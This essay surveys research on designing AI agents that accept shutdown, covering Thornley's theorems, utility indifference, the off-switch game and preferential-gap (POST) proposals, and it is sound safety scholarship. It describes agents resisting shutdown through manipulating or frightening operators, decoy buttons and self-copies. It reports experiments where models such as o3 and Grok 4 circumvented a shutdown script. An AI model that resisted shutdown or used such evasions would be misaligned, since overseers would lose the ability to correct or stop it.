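# Designing AI agents that accept shutdown: preference conditions and costly precommitment

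## The shutdown problem and the terms needed to state it

An artificial agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages, running code or moving a robot arm. The people in charge of an agent may want to switch it off, perhaps because they discover that they gave it the wrong goal. A single command is enough to switch off most software, but it may not be enough for an agent that knows people can switch it off, would achieve more of its goal by staying on, and can interfere. The shutdown problem is how to design such an agent so that it leaves the decision to people and still does useful work.

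In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) describes the problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues goals competently. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero meets the first two requirements without any special design, because it has no information that anyone could turn it off and could not interfere even if it had. The requirements become difficult to meet for agents that could disable the button, copy themselves to another server, or persuade their operators not to press it.

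The ban on causing a press is needed because an agent that wants to be shut down but cannot reach the button might do something alarming so that its operators press it. Competence must also be required, because a machine that does nothing would meet the other two requirements. Thornley adds the practical concern that if the only agents that accept shutdown are useless, developers may choose to build useful ones that do not accept it.

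### Shutdown and corrigibility

The shutdown problem comes from the broader question of how to build an AI system that cooperates with people who are trying to correct it, which Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) posed in *Corrigibility*. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates, and preferably helps with, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports them. It also keeps the programmers able to correct it as it rewrites itself or builds other agents. Soares and colleagues used the shutdown button as a simple case of corrigibility that they could state mathematically.

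Thornley's requirements keep the part about the button and drop most of the rest, so an agent could meet them and still resist retraining or fail to repair a broken button. It is less clear whether they cover other agents that the agent builds. Soares and colleagues explicitly require any sub-agent or successor to obey shutdown commands too. Thornley has no separate requirement for this, though he counts enlisting another agent to block the button as one way of preventing a press. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) uses an even narrower version. He refers to shutdown requests instead of a button, and he drops the ban on causing them because an agent heading for a catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage its own shutdown.

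The usual explanation for why an agent would resist shutdown is that staying on is a means to nearly any end. A robot sent for coffee cannot fetch it once it is off, and the same is true of almost any other errand. Experiments are needed to determine how far current models behave this way. *ShutdownMod* (2026), for example, inserts shutdown requests into recorded agent runs. The theoretical question is whether the structure of an agent's preferences alone, whatever its goal, pushes it towards interfering with shutdown.

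### Trajectories, lotteries and preferences

In Thornley's framework, time is divided into steps. At each timestep, the world is in some state and the agent takes an action, which affects how likely each possible next state is. A trajectory is a whole sequence of states and actions ending in shutdown, or informally, one possible life of the agent. Its trajectory-length is the number of timesteps before shutdown. For example, if an agent's job is to discover facts, ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ can stand for a trajectory of length 2, in which the agent discovers six facts at the first timestep and two at the second, then shuts down at the third.

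An agent seldom knows which trajectory an action will lead to, so each action gives it a lottery, which is a probability distribution over trajectories. The probabilities are the agent's own estimates, and they may be far from the real odds if the agent is badly informed.

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (January 2026 version), defines preference by behaviour rather than feelings. An agent prefers X to Y if it would choose X every time in a choice between the two. It lacks a preference if it would choose at random, sometimes X and sometimes Y. He does not claim that this is all a preference is, but behaviour is what matters for building an agent that accepts shutdown, and developers can train and measure it. His 2024 theorems start from a more abstract relation, weak preference (preferring X to Y or being indifferent between them), and tie it to behaviour with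 the assumption that an agent never chooses an option when it strictly prefers another available one. The later definition adds that an agent without a preference chooses at random.

### Two ways of having no preference

Thornley's example is a customer at an ice cream shop. On Monday the customer chooses at random between pistachio and mint. On Tuesday the options are pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, and the customer still chooses at random. On Wednesday the pistachio has run out, and the customer reliably chooses mint with chocolate chips over plain mint.

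No scoring of the flavours can represent this customer's choices, though there is nothing bizarre about them. Choosing randomly between pistachio and mint would require the two to have equal scores, and so would choosing randomly between pistachio and mint choc chip. Mint and mint choc chip would then have the same score, but the customer always chooses mint choc chip over mint.

The customer has a preferential gap between pistachio and mint, which is a lack of preference that remains when one of the options is made somewhat better or worse. Indifference, by contrast, becomes a preference if either option is made even slightly better or worse. Someone indifferent between two identical cups of coffee will prefer one if it comes with a biscuit. An agent's preferences are complete if it has no preferential gaps, and incomplete otherwise.

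A gap can have limits. If the shop put raisins in the mint, Thornley would reliably take the pistachio. But some improvements and some losses leave the choice as random as it was.

### When an agent will touch the button

Thornley's 2024 paper contains three theorems, which he calls the First, Second and Third. They rest on nine conditions, most of which look modest individually.

| Condition | What it requires of the agent | Theorem |
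|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Its preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is on offer | All three |
| Transitivity | If it weakly prefers X to Y, and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z | All three |
| Backward Induction | It predicts what it would choose or receive at the next timestep, and judges its present actions accordingly | First |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | It is indifferent between lives that differ only in whether it tried to influence the button | First |
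| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | It does not mind moving probability between prospects to which it is indifferent | First |
| Better Chances | It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a larger chance of X (with Y otherwise) to a smaller one | First |
| Completeness | It has no preferential gaps | Second, Third |
| Pareto Indifference | It is indifferent between lives with the same utility at every timestep and the same time of shutdown | Third |
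| Patience | In the case at hand, it gives up some utility early for enough extra utility later | Third |

The First Theorem concerns an agent with three actions. It can Leave the button alone, in which case it expects a press with probability *g*. It can try to Prevent a press, which lowers the probability to *f*, or try to Cause one (Thorstad calls this action Press), which raises the probability to *h*. The agent shuts down immediately if the button is pressed and otherwise keeps running. By stipulation, the actions change only the probability of a press, not what happens after the button is pressed or left unpressed.

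Let *U* be the agent's prospects if the button stays unpressed and *P* its prospects if the button is pressed. Suppose that *g* is 0.5 and *f* is 0.1. By Backward Induction, the agent treats Leave as an even chance of *U* or *P*, and Prevent as a nine-in-ten chance of *U*. If it prefers *U* to *P*, then by Better Chances it prefers the lottery with the higher chance of *U*. By Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, it does not count the attempt itself against Prevent. So the agent always chooses Prevent. By the same reasoning, an agent that prefers *P* to *U* chooses Cause.

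The theorem does not assume Completeness. If the agent lacks a preference between *U* and *P*, Better Chances gives it no preference for shifting the odds either way. The theorem therefore applies only when the agent prefers one to the other, and the next question is how often it will.

Thorstad objects that the First Theorem leaves out what happens when somebody asks the agent to stop. His dog prefers to eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, he argues, a shutdown request gives the agent evidence that carrying on could turn out very badly, so the agent may come to prefer being off. An agent with some respect for human wishes may also prefer not to defy a request, and that preference violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.

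The point about evidence is consistent with the theorem. If a request changes the agent's beliefs so that it now prefers *P* to *U*, the theorem still applies, but with the opposite result. The point about respect contradicts one of the theorem's premises, and Thornley had considered this kind of objection. He doubts that designers could rely on a trained aversion to meddling. The agent may have learned to avoid only the particular methods that came up in training, or its aversion may be too weak when it has enough to gain. Thorstad answers that an agent can heed an emphatic warning without doing everything people want. He is right that the theorem alone, without further assumptions about what agents will believe and care about, doesn't show how likely dangerous resistance is. But it still serves Thornley's more limited purpose of listing conditions, at least one of which a designer has to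 break.

### The knife edge

The Second Theorem implies that an agent with complete preferences will rarely lack a preference about when it shuts down. Suppose the agent that discovers facts lacks a preference between a short life with three facts and a long life with three facts. Because its preferences are complete, it must be indifferent between them. It prefers four facts to three when the lives are equally long, so by Transitivity it also prefers a long life with four facts to the short life with three. By the First Theorem, it will then act to prevent a press. If the long life instead had only two facts, the agent would prefer the short life and act to cause a press.

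So even the smallest change to an exact balance gives the agent a preference for one life or the other. Thornley calculates how rare balance is in an example where a short life and a long life can each contain from zero to five facts, and more facts are always better at a given length. This makes 36 pairs of one short life and one long life. Each short life can balance against at most one long life, because two long lives with different numbers of facts cannot both be exactly as good as the same short one. At most 6 pairs therefore balance, and the agent has a preference in at least 30.

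Thornley acknowledges that real agents will not have preferences as neat as these, but the lesson holds under weaker assumptions. A useful agent must have preferences between many lives of equal length, since otherwise nobody could rely on it to do its job well rather than badly. Given Completeness and Transitivity, those preferences lead to preferences between lives of different lengths. The more finely the agent discriminates between lives of equal length, the fewer exact ties it has between lives of different lengths.

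Soares and colleagues had reached a similar result for agents that maximise expected utility. They gave the agent one utility function for when the button is not pressed and another for when it is, with a payoff *c* for shutting down properly after a press. But *c* is hard to choose. If it is too low, the agent will use resources to prevent a press, and if it is too high, the agent will use resources to cause one.

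An invented example shows how narrow the range of *c* is in which the agent leaves the button alone. Suppose an unpressed button is worth 10 to the agent, a pressed one is worth *c*, and the chance of a press is 0.5 if the agent does nothing. Doing nothing is then worth 5 + 0.5*c*. Suppose the agent can cut the chance of a press to 0.1, but doing so lowers the value of an unpressed button to 9. That option is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1*c*, which is more than doing nothing when *c* is below 7.75. If the agent can instead raise the chance of a press to 0.9, with the same loss of value, it will do so when *c* is above 10.25. It leaves the button alone when *c* is between these two values.

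More than one value of *c* is safe here only because interfering has a cost. If that cost falls from 1 to 0.1, the safe range for *c* shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025. If interfering costs nothing, only 10 is safe. Soares and colleagues can set *c* to the right value in their small model, and one family of rival designs tries to keep the two sides balanced in general. A more obvious hope is to make interference costly and accept an imperfect balance.

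### How much an agent will pay

The Third Theorem undermines that hope. It also drops the First Theorem's assumption that meddling leaves everything else unchanged. In practice, meddling takes time, energy and computing power that the agent could have spent on its goal. This gives the agent a reason not to meddle, but Thornley shows that the reason weakens as the agent becomes more patient, meaning more willing to accept less now for more later.

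In his example, the fact-discovering agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second timestep than 50 at the first, which requires little patience. So it prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩. Suppose also that a timestep with no discoveries has no positive or negative value to the agent, so it is indifferent between ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ and ⟨50, shutdown⟩. By Transitivity, it prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩. It would therefore give up all 50 facts at the first timestep, and whatever resources it would have used to find them, to avoid shutdown at the second.

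In general form, take a life that yields utility *i* at an earlier timestep and *j* at a later one, and compare it with the same life cut short by shutdown just before *j*. Completeness leaves three possibilities:

- The agent prefers the full life. Patience supplies a variant that the agent likes even better, with an amount *e* less at the earlier timestep and sufficiently more at the later one. By Transitivity the agent prefers this variant to shutdown, so it would give up *e* early on to avoid being off.
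- The agent prefers the life cut short. Patience also supplies a variant that the agent likes less than the full life, with *e* more early on and a sufficiently large loss later. The agent prefers shutdown to this variant, so it would forgo *e* early on to bring shutdown about.
- The agent is exactly indifferent. Then both of these results hold.

In the last case, the agent is exactly indifferent between a particular long life and a particular short one. It will still make sacrifices to avoid shutdown when the continuation on offer is slightly better than that long life, and to bring shutdown about when the continuation is worse. A more patient agent, which needs less later gain to justify an early sacrifice, will make a larger sacrifice for any given gain.

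The theorem concerns which whole lives an agent prefers, so it does not show that an actual agent will find a way to make the trade. In the example, giving up the 50 facts guarantees survival, whereas a real attempt might fail. Designers could also try to make meddling require a larger sacrifice than the agent would accept. But they would have to keep increasing that sacrifice as their agents became more patient, and patience is a large part of what makes an agent useful for long tasks.

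For each condition in the theorems, Thornley asks whether one could train a useful agent to violate it, and whether the violation would keep the agent from interfering with the button. In 2024 he found no condition for which both answers were clearly yes. An agent that violated Backward Induction, for instance, would not think even one timestep ahead. Completeness was one of the conditions he thought worth pursuing, and the ice cream example suggests why. If an agent had a preferential gap between a short life and a long one, an extra fact in the long life would not necessarily make it resist shutdown, just as the chocolate chips did not draw the customer away from pistachio.

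The first remaining question is which preferences would remove an agent's incentive to resist shutdown while leaving it able to do its work. The second is whether an agent with those preferences would still give something up, before it knows how things will turn out, to commit itself, or a machine it builds, to resisting shutdown later.

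## Choosing what kind of preference to give the agent

A designer can train an agent to dislike tampering with the button, compensate the agent for shutdown, or leave it with preferential gaps. Each option violates one of the theorems' conditions. The First Theorem doesn't cover an agent that defers to people because it is unsure what they want. An agent that wants to be off fits the theorem, so a designer who chooses this option accepts the theorem's conclusion.

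### Deferring to people who know better

If an agent is trying to serve people but doesn't know exactly what they want, their decision to stop it is useful evidence. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) models this idea with a robot and a human. The robot wants the human to do as well as possible but doesn't know how good its planned action would be for her. It moves first, and can act without asking her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off, which is worth zero.

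In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) explains the game with an example from Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, could book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice likes the hotel and approves, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. Otherwise she refuses and gets zero. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average.

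This holds in general if the human approves exactly those actions that do not harm her. Waiting is then never worse than the robot's best alternative, and it is better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Even a confident robot should wait, though it has less to gain. If Rob's range is −10 to 90, booking without asking is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

The First Theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes the agent's choice changes only the chance of a press and not what follows. In the off-switch game, the choice changes both. With the original range, a booking is worth 30 on average if Alice has approved it and 10 if the agent bypasses her.

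Neth's main objection is that a small amount of error can eliminate the benefit of asking. Suppose that Rob's range is −10 to 90 and that Alice's answer is the opposite of what she wants with probability ε. Asking is then worth 0.9(1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1ε × 5, or 40.5 − 41ε. If ε is above about 1.2%, this is less than the 40 Rob expects from booking without asking. Lowering the error rate does not solve the problem, because a sufficiently confident robot will still stop deferring. Better microphones would not solve it either, because people sometimes lie about what they want, even to themselves.

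Rob might still be happy to hear Alice's answer, but learning it would leave him free to ignore her, whereas deferring means doing what she says. If ε is 2%, Rob would book the hotel whichever answer she gave.

Neth accepts that an agent with sensible initial beliefs can reasonably overrule someone whose answers are unreliable. But designers turned to uncertainty because they did not know how to write down the right goal, and they may find it just as hard to write down the right initial beliefs about what people want. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a similar result by Carey, in which an agent with mistaken beliefs about people's values or rationality continues to resist correction. It also describes a loophole that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noticed themselves. An agent that can get the same information elsewhere may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide.

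Neth also doubts that agents will always want to learn. The case for asking resembles the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that free information never leaves an agent worse off in expectation. That theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its probabilities by the standard rule, conditionalization. Agents that give extra weight to the worst outcomes sometimes prefer not to know. Exact conditionalization is also computationally intractable, so a realistic agent should not be certain that it will succeed. These problems remove the guarantee, but they do not show how often an agent would refuse to learn. The objection about misleading answers is more worrying in practice because people often give misleading answers.

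Even if the human is perfectly rational, the guarantee does not hold when she and the agent know different things. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an assistant has code for deleting files. The human knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. If the assistant always asks before running the code, her best policy on version 1.0 is to refuse, because code for version 2.0 would crash her computer, but she then also refuses version 1.0 code that would have worked. The assistant can serve her better by sometimes acting without asking.

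Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, defend a more limited role for uncertainty. They prove that when the human makes mistakes, a robot will remain under her supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about her utility function. This is a necessary condition, so it does not contradict Neth's examples.

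Some of a person's apparent mistakes are really preferential gaps. Companies often train language models by asking people which of two answers is better, without letting them say that they cannot compare the two. A person who has to choose anyway may choose differently the next time. A robot that assumes she has complete preferences will treat this as irrationality, which, by Neth's calculation, gives it less reason to defer to her.

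### Training an aversion to tampering

A more direct approach is to make the agent dislike interfering with the button, which violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. Thornley describes how developers might train this preference by putting the agent in an environment where it can block someone's access to the button and giving it less reward when it does. After enough episodes, the agent would reliably leave the button alone.

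But the aversion may be too narrow, as Thornley warned. An agent that no longer blocks the button might still talk its operators out of pressing it, set up a decoy button, or build a copy of itself that ignores the button. Developers can train against each of these workarounds, but there is no obvious limit to how many exist.

One reason is that tampering is a complicated concept. In his later paper on POST, Thornley points out that an agent can avoid an early shutdown by manipulating the user or by satisfying them. Only manipulation counts as resisting shutdown, since satisfying the user is the agent's job. The difference depends on what people want, so an agent needs a good grasp of human preferences to have the right aversion.

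His other worry was that the aversion may be too weak once the agent has more to gain than it did in training. The Third Theorem makes this more worrying, because patient agents will sometimes sacrifice a lot to influence whether the button is pressed. They might act despite the aversion or search for a method that training missed.

*The Veto Variable* attributes a more optimistic view to Paul Christiano. On this view, if training rewards deference and penalises attempts to avoid shutdown, corrigibility is plausibly a stable state for the agent to settle into. That may be true, but Thornley would reply that nobody can yet inspect an agent well enough to check whether it has become corrigible, and that it would behave well in training either way.

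### Compensating the agent for shutdown

Designers could instead try to remove the agent's reason to care about the button. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A capable AI would try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposes making the AI indifferent to the explosion.

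Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the general problem as how to combine two utility functions with a switch that moves the agent from one to the other. The agent should not want to flip the switch or prevent it from being flipped, and it should want to keep the switch working even when it can modify itself.

The usual method is to add a correction to the agent's payoff after a press. Let *a* be what the agent does before anyone decides whether to press the button. Let *N*(*a*) be its expected payoff if nobody presses it, and *S*(*a*) its expected payoff from shutting down if somebody does. The correction is the difference between them:

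θ(*a*) = *N*(*a*) − *S*(*a*)

If the probability of a press is *p*(*a*), the agent's expected utility is then

*p*(*a*) × [*S*(*a*) + θ(*a*)] + [1 − *p*(*a*)] × *N*(*a*) = *N*(*a*).

The probability of a press no longer appears in the calculation, so the agent gains nothing merely by changing it. In the earlier example, where an unpressed button was worth 10 and meddling reduced this to 9, the agent would compare 10 with 9 and leave the button alone. Designers don't have to guess the right payoff for shutdown, because the correction adjusts to what the agent would otherwise have achieved.

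The adjustment also makes the agent's preferences violate Option Set Independence. Shutdown is worth 10 to the agent when the available work is worth 10, and 20 when the work is worth 20. Whether the agent prefers shutdown to a given alternative therefore depends on its other options.

But an agent that cares only about *N*(*a*) behaves as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it could spend time saving its work so that shutdown does less damage. This would reduce *N* from 10 to 9 but raise *S* from 2 to 8. If the chance of a press is 90%, an agent without the correction would save its work, because its expected payoff would rise from 2.8 to 8.1. With the correction, the agent compares 10 with 9 and does not save its work.

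For the same reason, the agent won't give up anything to repair a broken button or to tell its operators something that would make them want to press it. Such an agent can fail the standard that Carey and Everitt (2023) set in *Human Control*. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, summarise that standard as requiring an agent to obey every shutdown request, never make shutdown harmful, and ensure that people request shutdown whenever it would do more harm than good by continuing. Utility indifference gives the agent no reason to meet the last requirement. It can even encourage the agent to manage the news by arranging to be shut down after bad news, so that *N*, which ignores those cases, looks better.

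A different correction could make the agent act as if the probability of a press were some fixed value *q* instead of zero. That correction is [(*p* − *q*)/*p*] × (*N* − *S*), where *p* is the actual probability. If *q* is 0.5, the agent in the example saves its work, because saving is worth 8.5 and not saving is worth 6. But it would make the same choice even if a press were almost impossible, so its preparations still do not respond to the real risk.

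Other designs in this family give the agent a reason to protect its safety mechanism. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) adds a safety layer to a utility-maximising agent and proves that the layer works in a large set of environments. Agents with this layer have an incentive to protect its key parts, though a strong enough outside attacker may still break it.

Holtman's *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) presents a later design, which adds an input terminal through which people can correct the agent's goals or switch it off. The safety layer partly, and sometimes fully, removes the agent's incentive to manipulate this process. Holtman describes the effect as a kind of bureaucratic blindness. The description also fits the formula above, under which the agent acts as if nobody could remove it from its task.

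### Making the agent want to be off

Since it is hard to stop an agent from caring about shutdown, perhaps the agent should be designed to want it. Gunter and colleagues describe a way to do this from a 2016 paper by Martin and colleagues. The agent gets a negative reward in every state except shutdown, which has zero reward and which it cannot leave. If the agent knows its environment and chooses optimally, it will shut down as soon as it can.

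A shutdown-seeking agent is unlikely to resist anyone who wants to switch it off, but it also won't do much work. A natural fix is to make shutdown available only after the agent finishes a task. Thornley thinks shutdown-seeking agents would probably be of little use, but he mentions Goldstein and Robinson's defense of them in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2025) as a challenge to his view.

The repair works only if the task is the easiest route to shutdown. Suppose that the agent receives a penalty of 1 per timestep, the task takes 20 timesteps, and frightening the operators into pressing the button takes 3. The agent then does better by frightening the operators, for a penalty of 3, than by doing the task, for a penalty of 20. The First Theorem predicts such manipulation by an agent that prefers a pressed button, which is why Thornley's definition of the problem rules out causing the button to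 be pressed. Designers would have to ensure that every other route, including those they had not thought of, carried a larger penalty than the task.

Gunter and colleagues prove a result that makes the approach somewhat more attractive. Suppose that in one environment every policy within ε of the best possible score shuts down in fewer than *N* steps on average. In a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of the best that does not play dead will then shut down in fewer than *N* + 1 steps on average. An agent plays dead if it enters a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. So an agent that reliably shuts down in testing will still do so after a small change in its environment, unless the change gives it a way to play dead. However, the theorem assumes near-optimal behaviour, and it doesn't help with getting the agent to do useful work before it shuts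 down.

### Leaving the agent with preferential gaps

Thornley's proposal drops Completeness. He wants agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). An agent with POST has preferences between many pairs of lives of the same length, but none between lives of different lengths. In behavioural terms, it reliably chooses the better of two equally long lives, but chooses at random between a long life and a short one.

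Thornley shows how little this requires of the agent's goals with the example of an agent that only wants paperclips. When two lives are equally long, it prefers the one with more paperclips. When one life is longer, it has no preference between them, even if the longer life contains a million times as many paperclips. The gap is therefore wider than the ice cream customer's, which adding raisins could close. The hope is that if somebody later finds that paperclips were the wrong goal, the agent will not stop them from switching it off.

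That safety is modest, because the agent could do damage before anyone presses the button and POST does not improve its goal. Gunter and colleagues suggest that the damage would probably be limited, because people could shut the agent down as soon as they noticed the damage. This assumes that they notice in time. But an agent that does not resist shutdown at least has no reason to deceive people to avoid it.

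As an example of an agent that could do useful work, Thornley considers one that prefers more money in its user's bank account. It would still try to make as much money as possible in a life of any given length. POST alone doesn't determine what this agent will do when it doesn't know how long it will run. Thornley needs further conditions to derive Neutrality, which rules out making sacrifices merely to make one length more likely than another.

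Benavoli and colleagues also reject complete preferences, but the gaps they have in mind are in the human's preferences, as in the case of the person comparing two answers. They solve the shutdown problem differently. They first assume that the value of obeying a shutdown instruction is independent of the value of the task, so that the two add up, and show that under this assumption an agent cannot be both useful and willing to shut down. They then let the human's preference depend on what she has said, so that she prefers the agent to shut down or continue according to what she asks.

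This is still not enough if a very valuable task can outweigh obedience. Benavoli and colleagues therefore give the instruction lexical priority. The agent first compares its options by whether they obey the instruction, and considers the task only to break ties. Such preferences are called non-Archimedean because no amount of success at the task can add up to the value of obedience.

If obedience has lexical priority, no other preference can outweigh it, which addresses the worry that an aversion to disobeying might be too weak. The agent must still learn what counts as disobeying, and Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that the required preference is hard to learn from data. The priority can also be too strong. If the agent ranks uncertain options by their chance of obedience, it will sacrifice any amount of work for the smallest increase in that chance. A rule about obeying instructions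 also doesn't by itself stop the agent from influencing which instructions it receives. For example, the agent could persuade the human to say "continue" and then obey her.

### Whether an agent would comply once asked

Special preference conditions might be unnecessary if an agent with ordinary goals would stop when asked. Thorstad argues that the theorems describe unconditional preferences, but what matters is what the agent prefers given that a person has asked it to stop. He illustrates the difference with his dog, which is willing to drop food on command.

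In his version of the First Theorem's setting, people can request shutdown before the agent decides what to do about the button, and say how worried they are. A stronger warning gives the agent more reason to prefer being off.

Thorstad also examines the evidence that current models resist shutdown. In an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, thirteen models worked through maths problems and then learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the script between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt also told them to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over everything else. Researchers at DeepMind tested three models and eliminated resistance in all of them by explaining how to comply.

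These results suggest that models from 2025 often resisted because they interpreted their job as finishing the task. That fits Thorstad's view that an agent may comply when the request is clear. But Benavoli and colleagues report that, in the same experiment, most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which should normally take precedence over what the user writes. None of these models had much to gain by disobeying, so the experiment doesn't test whether they would still comply if they had a lot to gain.

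The argument from conditional preferences also has a gap, because an agent that would comply with a request may still try to ensure that nobody makes one. A dog that always drops food when told to might learn to eat out of sight. Thorstad requires agents not to prevent requests, but whether a preference for complying leads to this depends on why the agent complies. If it sees requests as useful evidence, it has a reason to let people make them, subject to the problems that Neth describes. If it merely dislikes defying people, it could avoid the discomfort by hiding its actions from them or by building a machine that cannot hear them.

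### Why a simple condition might be easier to instil

Thornley agrees that developers' first line of defence should be to try to make agents do what people want (Full Alignment), and their second should be to try to make agents averse to resisting shutdown (Reliable Aversion). But he worries that training could achieve neither. Developers might reward the wrong behaviour, or the agent might learn the wrong lesson even when they reward the right behaviour. They cannot reliably check what the agent has learned, and it might start working against them partway through training.

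Both goals are complicated because they depend on human preferences, and Thornley thinks this makes all four problems worse. So he looks for a third line of defence among simple conditions that don't mention human preferences. His example is that if an agent always chooses X over Y, and Y over Z, it always chooses X over Z. Decision theorists have long derived surprising results from a few such conditions, including the rule of maximising expected utility, and Thornley hopes to derive willingness to shut down in the same way. POST is a good starting point because developers don't need to instil any particular goal, only to make the agent choose at random between lives of different length.

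Thorstad is not persuaded that agents will be so badly misaligned that they ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe. He also thinks agents would be less useful if they had no preference between longer and shorter lives.

I. J. Good's theorem and the off-switch game show that an agent can have good reasons to listen, so Thorstad is right that resistance does not follow from having goals. But his reasons for expecting compliance depend on the agent having roughly the right beliefs about people, or caring enough about what they want. Training might get either wrong. If it does, an emphatic warning may not help, whereas POST could still work in an agent that cares only about paperclips.

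It is harder to judge how much easier POST would be to instil. Thornley cites research suggesting that neural networks learn simple patterns more readily than complex ones, but a condition that is simple to write down may not be simple for a network to learn. POST also depends on a definition of when an agent's life ends. Carey and Everitt count a system as shut down only if its subagents have shut down too, and Gunter and colleagues note that the creation of subagents may be hard to quantify in practice. An agent that chooses at random between short and long runs of its own program but leaves a copy running elsewhere has not learned the intended condition. Still, it looks easier to specify when a system and its copies have stopped than to specify everything that people would count as manipulation.

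| Design | What the agent must learn | Relation to the theorems | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference from uncertainty | Accurate beliefs about people's wishes and how reliably they express them | Falls outside the First Theorem's setting | A confident agent may overrule people |
| Trained aversion | A strong dislike of every kind of tampering | Drops Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | The aversion may be too narrow or too weak |
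| Utility indifference | A correction that makes shutdown worth as much as continuing | Drops Option Set Independence | The agent does not prepare for shutdown |
| Shutdown-seeking | A desire to be off | Accepts the First Theorem's conclusion | The agent may stop work early or provoke a press |
| Lexical priority for instructions | Obedience that no task can outweigh | Makes the value of shutdown depend on the instruction | The agent may influence the instruction |
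| POST | Random choice between lives of different length | Drops Completeness | It needs further conditions to cover uncertainty about length |

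## Stating neutrality about the time of shutdown and deriving it

Thornley derives Neutrality from POST by first extending POST from trajectories to lotteries, then adding an assumption about when an agent will give something up to change the odds.

### What POST requires

POST has two clauses. The agent has preferences between many pairs of equally long lives, and it has none between lives of different lengths.

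Suppose a life can only be short or long, and the agent wants money for its user. It ranks short lives by how much money they bring in, and long lives the same way. But it has no ranking that includes both, so it has a preferential gap between any short life and any long one. In an earlier post on the proposal, Thornley included the gap in the definition of POST. The later wording mentions only a lack of preference, but this still implies a gap whenever the agent prefers some lives to others of the same length.

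The first clause of POST does not specify which lives of equal length the agent must rank, or how many, so an agent could satisfy POST and still have preferential gaps between some of them.

### From lives to lotteries

An uncertain agent chooses between lotteries, and Thornley sorts pairs of lotteries by how far their possible lengths overlap. In each row of this table, the first lottery gives a 60% chance of length 1 and a 40% chance of length 2.

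| Second lottery | Lengths in common | Name for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 90% length 1, 10% length 2 | All | Same-length |
| 100% length 1 | Some | Part-shared-length |
| 30% length 1, 70% length 3 | Some | Part-shared-length |
| 20% length 3, 80% length 4 | None | Different-length |

Two lotteries form a same-length pair if they have the same possible lengths, even if the probabilities differ. For example, a lottery with a 99% chance of length 1 and a 1% chance of length 2 forms a same-length pair with one that reverses those odds.

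The counterpart of POST for lotteries is Preferences Only Between Same-Length Lotteries (POSL). Thornley thinks developers could train an agent to satisfy POSL directly, by the method they would use for POST. He also derives POSL from POST and three further conditions, which he expects competent agents to satisfy without special training. For the derivation, he has to show that the agent lacks a preference between different-length lotteries, and then that it lacks one between part-shared-length lotteries.

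### Lotteries with no lengths in common

For different-length lotteries, Thornley uses Negative Dominance, the condition that an agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second.

If two lotteries have no lengths in common, every life the first could produce differs in length from every life the second could produce. By POST, the agent has no preference between any life from the first lottery and any life from the second. By Negative Dominance, it therefore has no preference between the lotteries.

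Negative Dominance looks hard to deny, because an agent that violated it would always choose one lottery over another without preferring any possible outcome of the first to any possible outcome of the second. But the condition is more controversial for agents with incomplete preferences. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proves that if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes, Negative Dominance conflicts with a standard axiom called Independence. Independence requires that if an agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a mixture of X and Z to a mixture of Y and Z in the same proportions.

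This conflict does little to weaken Thornley's argument, because neutral agents violate Independence anyway. Lederman also constructs a theory that keeps Negative Dominance and drops Independence, and shows that it is consistent.

A different challenge comes from Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*. They combine Negative Dominance with a principle they call Personal Good to argue that rankings of lives and outcomes by their value are complete. They think anyone committed to incomparable options would most naturally respond by rejecting Negative Dominance. But Thornley's proposal needs both gaps and Negative Dominance.

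The dispute is about how valuable various outcomes are, whereas Thornley needs only a fact about how an agent chooses. An agent could satisfy Negative Dominance even if rationality did not require it. But the dispute makes it less safe to assume that every competent agent will satisfy it by default. If some agents don't, developers could still try to train POSL directly.

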